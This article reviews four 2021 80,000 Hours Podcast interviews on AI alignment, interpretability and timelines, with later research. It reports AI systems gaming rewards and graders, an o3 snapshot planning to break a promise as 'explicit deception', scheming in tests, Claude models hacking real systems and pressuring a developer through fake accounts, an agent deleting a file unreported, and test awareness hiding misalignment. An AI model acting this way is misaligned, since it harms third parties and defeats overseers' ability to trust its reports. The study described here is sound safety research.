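# The 80,000 Hours Podcast's 2021 interviews on AI: Brian Christian, Chris Olah, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky

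## What were the four interviews, and what is the alignment problem?

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is a series of long interviews about large global problems and what people can do about them. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Rob Wiblin, the organisation's head of research in 2021, hosted conversations that often lasted nearly three hours and came with full transcripts. By July 2026, the organisation listed 277 episodes.

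In 2021 the podcast published four long interviews on AI. On 19 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, discussed how a foundation should divide its money and when AI might transform the economy. On 5 March, Brian Christian, a science writer, discussed his book *The Alignment Problem*. On 4 August, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described his research on what happens inside neural networks. On 19 August, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that this could be the most important century in history.

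Open Philanthropy was also 80,000 Hours' largest donor, as Wiblin said on air. Two of the four guests worked there, which is a reason to look for criticism from elsewhere. Wiblin's audience overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and the Christian episode opens with a notice for one of its conferences. Christian was somewhat outside these circles. He had studied computer science and philosophy, was an affiliate of a safety research centre at Berkeley, and had interviewed about 100 people for the book.

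### Neural networks, training and rewards

All four guests assumed some knowledge of machine learning, most of which Christian explained in Wiblin and Harris's *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021). A neural network is a very large formula built from simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The units are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network does with any given input. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, had roughly 60 million connections, while GPT-3, an OpenAI language model widely discussed in early 2021, had 175 billion.

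Training means adjusting those weights. In the simplest kind, a program feeds the network a picture, compares the output with the right answer ("dog"), and uses calculus to shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. After enough repetitions, the network can also label pictures that were not in the training set. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

Reinforcement learning is harder, because nobody supplies the right answer. The system acts, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A rule called the reward function gives the system points for what it does. The points may come only at the end of a long chain of moves, so the learning algorithm has to determine which moves earned them.

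The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system do what its designers and users really want. Training pushes a system towards whatever scores highly on its reward function, and people are bad at writing down everything they care about. Christian credited the term to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who borrowed it in 2014 from economists writing about how to align the incentives of two parties to a contract.

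### Safety and fairness as one project

When Christian began work on the book in 2016, one group of researchers worried about catastrophe from future AI, and another worried about bias in the systems that courts and employers already used. He suspected they were working on the same problem. A parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion can both go wrong because someone optimised a stand-in for the real goal, or used training data that left out part of the world. About half the people he told about this idea early on disagreed.

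Christian's best evidence was a self-driving Uber that killed a woman in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The recognition software switched between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" many times a second, and recomputed her likely path from scratch each time. As far as he understood, the training data also contained no jaywalkers. Photo software that fails on dark-skinned faces has the same kind of gap in its data.

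The unity is convincing for failures of that type. Christian extended it to climate change, arguing that societies maximised profit or GDP and left the sea level out of the reward function. Wiblin objected that people have long known about this misalignment, and that it persists because some groups gain from it and the rest cannot coordinate, which better specification would not fix. Christian conceded the point, which also limits his original claim. Many fairness disputes are about whose goals a system should serve, and a method for making a machine faithfully follow its owner's wishes does not settle them. Christian had planned a tenth chapter on conflicting preferences but ran out of time and space.

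### How a system learns what to aim at

Christian's account of the technical work begins with hand-written rewards and moves towards increasingly indirect ways of conveying a goal. He starts with temporal difference learning, in which an algorithm corrects an earlier prediction without waiting for the outcome, because a later prediction is probably better. Suppose that on Monday someone puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80%, and on Tuesday at 60%. With a learning rate of one tenth, the algorithm would use the 20-point drop to move the Monday estimate from 80% to 78%. A chess program can likewise mark down a bad move as soon as its estimated chance of winning falls. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons appear to signal this kind of change in prediction, which Christian called one of his favourite stories in the history of science.

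An efficient learning rule doesn't help if the points reward the wrong behaviour. In the 1990s some Danish researchers wanted a simulated cyclist to ride to a destination. It would have learned nothing from points for arrival alone, because it would hardly ever arrive by chance, so they added points for progress towards the goal. When they came back after a long weekend, the program was riding in circles as fast as it could. It scored points during the half of each lap when it was approaching the destination and lost none during the other half.

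The fix is to subtract reward for moving away from the goal. Let $\Phi(s)$ measure how close a position $s$ is to the goal, and let each move from $s$ to $s'$ earn $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The intermediate terms cancel along any route, so a full circle earns zero. Christian's general lesson was to reward states of the world, not actions. But he agreed with Wiblin that the work is like whack-a-mole, since each fix exposes another loophole, and he thought Russell was generally right that people should stop designing rewards by hand.

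Some tasks have the opposite problem and offer almost no points. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced a single program that could learn some 60 Atari games, most of them to a superhuman level. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored zero. To earn the first points in that game, the player must get past a ladder, a conveyor belt, a rope and an enemy to reach a key, and random play never gets there. People manage because they want to see the next room. DeepMind researchers therefore added a reward for images that the program had not met before, and it went on to play most of the game. But novelty is also a stand-in for what the designers want, and an agent can earn the reward without doing the task. When researchers at OpenAI and Berkeley put a television screen in a maze, their novelty-driven agent turned towards it and stayed there because the screen kept showing new pictures.

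Instead of learning from rewards, a machine can learn by copying a person. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a small network on his own steering and let it steer an army vehicle for two hours between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie while he worked the pedals. But a copy is never perfect. A slight error leaves the car at an angle that no good driver ever put it in, so the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the next error is larger. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, also at Carnegie Mellon, dealt with this by switching control at random between human and machine, so that the human demonstrated recoveries as well. Imitation also preserves the faults of the original, so a résumé filter trained on a company's hiring in the 1990s will by default repeat whatever was wrong with it.

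Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to behave in ways that earn points. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead observes someone's behaviour and infers what points it would maximise, so that a system can pursue the same goals. This is often easier than copying the behaviour itself, because a driver's goals (don't hit anything, keep moving, stay in lane) are far simpler than everything a driver does. A Stanford group used the method on a model helicopter. From a pilot's failed attempts at a stunt, the software inferred what the pilot was trying to do and then flew the stunt better than the pilot could. The drawback is that people do not always act on what they want. Christian knew someone with an alcohol addiction whose social media app kept showing them pictures of drink because those pictures held their gaze.

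That leaves goals that nobody can demonstrate. Most people can neither do a backflip nor describe one in terms of torque and momentum, though they know one when they see it. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others built a system that showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot flailing about and asked which looked more like a backflip. From the answers it fitted a reward function. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards that the function assigns to the two clips, it takes the chance that the person prefers clip A to be

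$$\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

and training adjusts the function until these chances match the person's choices. The robot then practised against the fitted function, produced new clips, and the questions began again. About 900 comparisons, an hour's work, were enough for clean backflips. Christian found this very encouraging, since the researchers themselves had not expected it to work. He was less sure that it would scale, and imagined asking someone to compare two front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and pick the happier world.

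The last idea in the sequence, *inverse reward design*, applies even when a designer has written out explicit points. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed that the system treat those points only as evidence of what the designer wants. The points are informative about the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, they could fit many different intentions, so the system should slow down or ask. A system with such doubts also has a reason to let people switch it off, because an attempt to do so suggests that it has misread the goal. Christian saw that this deference can go too far. If a driver's elbow knocks the autopilot's off button while nobody is holding the wheel, the car should not obey.

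### Rewards and cheating since 2021

Learning from human comparisons did scale, at least commercially. Christian had pointed to the early work on text summaries as something to watch. In 2022, OpenAI used people's rankings of answers to train InstructGPT and then its successor, ChatGPT, and the method became a standard part of making a chat model. Companies then added a great deal of reinforcement learning with automatic graders for coding and other tasks with checkable answers. These graders are programs that test, for instance, whether code runs correctly. This brought back the rider's problem on a much larger scale, because a grader is also a rule that somebody wrote down.

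A model that acts to score well with its grader behaves the same as one that acts to do the job, as long as the grader rewards doing the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety evaluator Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages. In one copy's documents, the grader favours one harmless coding style and OpenAI's leadership favours the opposite, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking as how much more often the model used a style when taught that the grader, rather than the leadership, favoured it. Across four snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards.

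The team then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates of broken promises:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
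| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was honest when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. These snapshots came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also clearer on some coding tests than on others. The team checked whether later snapshots had simply learned the documents better, and concluded that this and several other explanations could not adequately account for the change.

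Finished products vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was told to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

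The low scores are good evidence that developers can reduce cheating a lot. They are weaker evidence about motive, because a model that tracks what graders want would also do well if it recognised that it was being tested. A model's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. After being told that work passing the visible tests would count, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

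### Deception

Wiblin also asked about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI system hides its abilities until nobody can interfere. Christian was not very worried, mainly because he expected other failures to come first. A system that bullshits just says whatever works, whereas lying requires it to represent both the truth and what the listener thinks, and to choose words that mislead. "I'm more worried about the bullshit than about the explicit deception, for now," he said. He gave the example of an OpenAI robot that was supposed to move an object to a particular spot. It instead moved the object to a place that only looked right from the camera's angle, because nobody had given it examples that distinguished the two.

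He did think that deception was "waiting for us at the end of that road", after a long struggle with plainer forms of misalignment. He hoped that by then we would have tools that no one has against human liars. Researchers can examine a network's insides, as Olah does, or ask a model a question, rewind it, ask a different one and compare the answers. He judged that the tools for looking inside the newest language models were about five years behind. Wiblin added that much depends on progress being gradual, so that failed early attempts at deception serve as warnings.

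Some recent cases resemble the plainer misalignment that Christian expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of hacking skill. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic wrote *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) when only three of the four were known. It traces those three, and a separate incident in British tests, to poor operational security and two faults in the models, neither of which requires an intent to deceive anyone: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

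The British incident is harder to classify as bullshit. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving harmful code.

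Researchers had found deception in the laboratory before then. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that several leading models behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests. A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Such tests can show that models will do this, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. In the promise-breaking experiment, one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked by hand contains a lie by Christian's own definition. The late o3 snapshot plans to make the promise and break it, and describes this in its written reasoning as "explicit deception".

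Christian seems to have been right about the order but wrong about how long the slog would last, since the scheming report came four and a half years after his interview. The misbehavior seen so far is mostly crude. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's catalogue, lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception. No agent in any of the catalogued incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents where it was in use.

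## Can researchers find out what a neural network is doing?

Monitoring and testing both depend on somebody knowing what to look for. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah worried that developers test their systems in the situations that concern them but not in those they never thought of. A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. It might behave well only because it is trying to get reward, a possibility that Højmark and colleagues later measured in o3, or it might rely on a bias that nobody has noticed. Language models in 2021 already gave false answers to questions that they answered correctly when the questions were worded differently.

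Olah's approach to this question was interpretability, research that examines the inside of a neural network to find out how it produces its outputs. He had worked on it on and off for about seven years, and several of his early methods had failed. He settled on a method he called "almost stupidly simple", which was to work out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which nobody can follow without knowing what the variables store.

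### Features and circuits

A feature is something in the input that a network detects, such as a curve or a change of colour. In Olah's work, a feature usually corresponded to one neuron, which fires (gives a high output) when the feature is present. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them, which together carry out one step of the network's computation.

One way to learn what a neuron detects is to run many pictures through the network and collect those that make it fire. These can mislead, because a neuron that fires for pictures of dogs may be responding to the grass behind them. Feature visualisation instead builds a picture from random noise. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's output, then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's output for picture $x$, and $\eta$ is a small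 step size, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Unlike ordinary training, this method keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. After many steps, everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire. The colours are lurid partly because a line detector fires most when the two sides of the line differ in colour, almost regardless of which colours they are.

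Once researchers have labelled the neurons, they can interpret the weights between them. Olah's example was a circuit for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One path of neurons detects left-facing heads in stages, and a parallel path does the same for right-facing heads. At every stage the two paths inhibit each other, so evidence for one direction counts against the other. At the end they merge into a neuron that fires for a dog's head facing either way.

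Researchers can easily make up a story like this after the fact, and a colleague had once told Olah that all interpretability research was bullshit. So he set a strict standard of proof. Researchers should be able to start with all the weights in a chunk of the network at zero, write in new ones by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, and put the result into the original network in place of the part they had studied. His group had done this for small chunks.

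### The same parts in different networks

Olah reported that the same features and even the same circuits formed in networks with different designs and different training pictures, which he called universality. If so, what researchers learn from one network may apply to others. Wiblin suspected that the networks were similar because researchers always train on cats, dogs and landscapes. Olah replied that networks trained only on buildings and scenes had many of the same early features. They differed mainly in later layers, where they had neurons for the angle from which someone is viewing a building. He was tempted to think that lines and curves are basic to any kind of vision, including ours, though he called this supposition.

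Researchers found some recurring features that nobody had predicted. High-low frequency detectors, for example, fire when one side of an image patch has fine texture and the other is smooth, as happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. They help the network find edges. Such discoveries are good evidence that the method does more than confirm researchers' guesses.

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, had stranger neurons in its last layers. One fired for photos of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Olah called these multimodal neurons. Neuroscientists had earlier found similar ones in people, including one for the actress Halle Berry. About 5% of CLIP's last layer was devoted to geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. He also found a neuron for nearly every trait that American discrimination law protects, including pregnancy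 and disability, and another for parenthood.

Those neurons are his best argument against relying on tests, since few people would have thought to check an image model for bias against parents. But they don't show that CLIP discriminates, and Olah thought a model might need to recognise offensive material to rebut it. When Wiblin asked whether interpretability had yet made any system work better, Olah knew of no compelling example. But interpretability had produced predictions that people could check. One correct prediction was that sticking a note reading "iPod" on an apple would confuse CLIP, because its neurons respond to writing as well as pictures.

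### Can the method scale?

The main objection, which Olah accepted as reasonable, was size. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. He had a number of replies:

- **Cleaner features.** Larger models have more features, but each one is often easier to understand. A weak model mixes things together because it lacks the capacity for the right distinctions. Olah cited work by Jacob Hilton in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more varied.
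- **Repeated patterns.** A network may contain many rotated copies of the same curve detector, all connected in the same way. Understanding one copy explains the rest, and this had simplified the curve circuits 50-fold.
- **Larger structures.** Neurons form clusters that Olah compared to tissues in a body. A doctor treating a heart need not examine the foot, and an auditor worried about manipulation could go straight to the parts that handle social reasoning.
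- **More people.** If the stakes were high enough, a thousand people could audit a network.
- **Automation.** AI systems could do the analysis. This was Olah's fallback, partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things, and partly because it combined two sets of immature ideas.

The 50-fold saving is the only one of these with a number, and it comes from vision, where a curve can appear at any angle. Language has no obvious equivalent. Olah had only just started working on language models, which combine ordinary layers of neurons with attention heads, components that move information between words. He had reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits in these models and found it easy.

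Wiblin also pointed out that far more researchers have studied the brain for decades without working out how it functions. Olah replied that neuroscientists can record only a few neurons at a time, whereas he could read every neuron and weight in an artificial network. A listener asked about systems whose thoughts are too complex for people to follow. Olah noted that image models were already better than he was at telling dog breeds apart, and that he had learned from studying them. He allowed that a network's ideas might become too alien to understand beyond some level, but thought that understanding systems up to somewhat above human level would still help safety a great deal.

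Olah's biggest worry after scale was polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. He didn't know why it happened. One possibility was that a network has too few neurons for all its concepts. A larger network might not solve this, because it would also have more concepts worth storing. Researchers could then miss something important because it was spread thinly across many neurons. Olah put his confidence in the whole programme at a little over 50%, and added that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic about it".

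### What partial success would be worth

Olah described four possible outcomes, from most to least ambitious. In the first, people understand everything inside a transformative AI system and can be sure it isn't lying to them. They might even have what he called microscope AI, a system valued for what people learn by studying it rather than for what it does for them. In the second, they understand only some things about the model, such as whether it is manipulating someone at the moment. In the third, they catch some problems with some probability, and each catch gives them another chance to build the system properly. In the fourth, they may miss the problems in the final system, but society learns how common such problems are from the ones found in earlier models. Olah thought concrete examples would make it much easier to persuade people to act together.

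Wiblin objected that finding 80% of the problems is little comfort if AI improves so fast that a single missed error is catastrophic. Olah agreed that the aim was still to catch them all, but said partial success helps if development is slow enough for people to react to what they find.

He had a separate hope that didn't depend on reading neurons. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's size, data or compute and its performance. For size it has roughly the form

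$$L = aN^{-k}$$

where $L$ is the model's error on its training task, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $a$ and $k$ are constants fitted to experiments. Every doubling of size multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-k}$, and a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line. Researchers can extend the line to predict how well a model will do before anyone builds it. Olah, crediting his colleague Jared Kaplan, wondered whether alignment might follow a similar law, depending on model size and on how much information about human preferences the training supplies. Safety research could then stop playing catch-up.

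Olah called this extremely speculative and gave a reason to doubt it. The overall error falls smoothly, but particular skills such as arithmetic can appear abruptly. If the ability to deceive people also appears abruptly, a smooth safety curve could fail to show it.

### Away from neurons and back

For several years after the interview, the field took polysemanticity as a reason to stop reading neurons directly. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. To separate these, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder. As *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on a Stanford website, explains, it rewrites a layer's activity $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

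$$x \approx \sum_i h_i d_i$$

with only a few of the weights $h_i$ active at a time, in the hope that each direction $d_i$ stands for one concept. Anthropic applied the method first to a tiny one-layer model and then to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. The disadvantage is that researchers end up studying an approximation of the network.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as compact as those from sparse autoencoders. The researchers traced which neurons caused a language model's answers and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as getting from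 the city to the state, and altering them changed the answer. This is evidence that the model reasons in intermediate steps. But the researchers chose short tasks whose steps a person could list in advance, and a circuit of neurons doesn't explain what determines which information the attention heads move. Showing that altering neurons changes an answer is also an easier test to pass than rebuilding the circuit by hand.

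In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former collaborator of Olah's who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. In 2019 he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons, which introduced the idea of superposition. He now says that no later part of the network uses that combination. Another famous neuron fired for both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

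Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version's. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that roughly 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that seem to detect a jumble of things started with one thing and extended to related ones. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He describes the audits as preliminary and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

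In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. To identify what a neuron adds, they used the J-lens, a technique that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

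In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others ran an experiment closer to Olah's splice test. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. They then switched a neuron off and simulated its strong activity from the description alone, which undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

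These results support Olah's 2021 assumption that the single neuron is a sensible place to start. They also partly support his hunch that better models have cleaner features, although InceptionV1's gains came from better design rather than greater size. AI agents now write the descriptions that he had hoped people would work out for themselves.

Model size remains a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest did (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about 20 times as many neurons in total. *Media Monitor* also relays two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, whose earlier work Olah had cited as grounds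 for optimism, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because even with a label for every neuron, researchers would still have to explain the circuits that connect them.

### Safety work without full understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that understanding AI systems was urgent. He thought recent advances had made it possible to do so before the systems become overwhelmingly powerful, and he called people's ignorance of how their own creations work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more modest on the 80,000 Hours Podcast the same year. He did not expect complete understanding, and he defended simple probes, which are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect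 one thing, such as a harmful request, in a model's internal activity. In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could try to solve directly.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda said that one of the cases that persuaded him was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had scored a suspiciously good 0% on tests for misalignment. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted the pattern, the misalignment score rose to 8%. Altering a model like this may disturb it in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily its true rate, but the result gave a good reason to distrust the 0%. The researchers didn't have to understand the whole network to get this result,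 so it belongs on the lower part of Olah's ladder.

Single neurons have had mixed success as safety tools. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that single neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This favours Nanda's probes for known dangers. But labelled examples exist only for problems that somebody has anticipated, and Olah worried mainly about unanticipated ones. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model, which is closer to what Olah wanted.

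Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved closer to Nanda's view. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes investigating incidents like the break-ins during hacking tests, where it matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

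One reason for the change is that companies have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which sets out the company's safety findings, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

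## When did Ajeya Cotra expect transformative AI, and how has the forecast held up?

How long researchers have to improve these tools depends on how soon much more capable systems arrive. Open Philanthropy needed to estimate when that would happen, because a foundation should prepare differently for a danger ten years away than for one fifty years away. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, based on conversations with technical advisers. Cotra spent about two years testing that figure, and explained the result in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021).

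Transformative AI means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. To make this measurable, Cotra defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster than in 2020. The economy was then growing 2–3% a year and doubling every 25 to 30 years, so the threshold is a doubling every two to three years. She called the threshold arbitrary but thought growth this fast would leave little room for plans made on a human timescale.

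Cotra's median date for transformative AI fell between 2050 and 2060, depending on how she felt about certain inputs that day. She gave a 12–15% chance by 2036 and 70–80% by the end of the century. Before the project she would have said 20% or 25% for 2036, so the research moved her dates later. It also frightened her more. She had pictured AI as a sudden event that might or might not happen, but now she saw an "onrushing tide" that would change the world long before AI became transformative.

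### From a brain to a date

Since the 1980s, forecasters had used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, then extended the trend in computer prices to see when a machine that fast would be cheap. Cotra gave his answer as roughly 2020, though *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says he predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999. She thought he had been right about the hardware. But a fast computer also needs the right program, and evolution took a very long time to find the one our brains run. Moravec left out the computation needed for that search. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who were advising Open Philanthropy around 2015, started working out how to include it.

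Cotra's version asks when one project could afford to train a transformative model. This depends on four quantities: the compute that training would take with 2020 algorithms ($C$), how many times more efficient algorithms have become since then ($A$), the price of an operation ($P$), and what the project is willing to spend ($S$). Training becomes affordable in the first year when

$$\frac{S}{P} \ge \frac{C}{A}$$

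For $C$, she started from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, who concluded that between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain, with a central estimate of $10^{15}$. Cotra multiplied this by ten because engineered things tend to be somewhat worse than their natural equivalents. She compared cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves, and left out jobs like long-distance haulage, for which there was little selection pressure. Wiblin suspected that the answer would vary hugely with the choice of comparison, and she agreed that it was fuzzy.

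That gives the compute needed to run a brain-sized model for a second. Training takes far more, and Cotra bounded it with two extreme comparisons. The lifetime anchor is the compute a human brain uses while growing up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for 30 years, that comes to about $10^{24}$ operations. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that and was plainly not transformative. The evolution anchor adds up the brain activity of all our ancestors since the first animals with neurons. Wiblin thought engineers could surely beat natural selection, which would make the evolution anchor too high. The lifetime anchor is probably too low, because a baby inherits a great deal that an untrained network lacks.

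Most of Cotra's probability lay in between, on three hypotheses about training a network of roughly brain size. If the model performs $F$ operations a second, needs $D$ data points, and must act for $H$ seconds before it learns whether it did well, then

$$C \approx F \times H \times D$$

Cotra relied on a scaling law in which the amount of data needed, $D$, grows as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.75, so a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as much data. The hard part was $H$, which she called the effective horizon length. A language model gets feedback after each word it predicts, whereas AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft, had to finish a game first. Partly for this reason, AlphaStar cost about as much to train as GPT-3, though it was about 3,000 times smaller.

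Nobody knew whether a transformative model could learn from tasks that gave feedback every few seconds or would need tasks lasting months. In May 2021, Cotra said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the three hypotheses ranged from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations. A year has about $3\times10^7$ seconds, so differences in task length can account for nearly all of that ten-million-fold range.

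Cotra had to choose how much weight to give each anchor, and most of her critics disputed those choices. She gave the lifetime anchor less weight because networks needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as many examples as a baby, and because somebody would probably have built transformative AI already if a billion dollars were enough. She gave little weight to a sixth anchor, based on the size of the human genome, because researchers rarely built models that way. Giving every anchor equal weight hardly changed the median, but it made a big difference to the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years.

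For the other three quantities, Cotra used single best guesses. She expected the price of a computing operation to halve every two and a half years, a compromise between the old pace of one to two years and the recent pace of three to four. The compute for GPT-3's training run had cost between $1 million and $10 million. She expected spending on a training run to reach $1 billion to $10 billion within a few years, then double every two years until it reached 1% of GDP, a share roughly in line with past megaprojects.

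A round-number example, much simpler than her spreadsheet, shows how such inputs lead to a date around 2050. Suppose training would take $10^{35}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 used about $3\times10^{23}$, so the gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose also that better algorithms and cheaper hardware each halve the cost of training every 2.5 years. By 2050, each would have halved it 12 times, a factor of 4,096, so together they would close 7.2 of the 11.5 orders. Increasing spending from $10 million to about $200 billion, or 1% of America's 2020 GDP, would close the remaining 4.3.

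Wiblin asked why such uncertain inputs didn't produce a range of thousands of years. Cotra's estimates of $C$ spanned about 20 orders of magnitude, but exponential trends cover a range that wide in decades. In the illustration, once spending has levelled off, a tenfold error in $C$ moves the date by only about four years.

### Can the brain tell us when?

When Wiblin asked how she was most likely to be wrong, Cotra said there was more room for error on the late side. A sceptic could say that 2020 algorithms would need vastly more compute than any of the anchors implied. She gave this less than a 50% chance. She argued that even AI experts have no trained intuition about what would be impossible with $10^{15}$ times as much compute. She also gave a 10% chance that the whole approach was mistaken, and called the horizon length a "big question mark".

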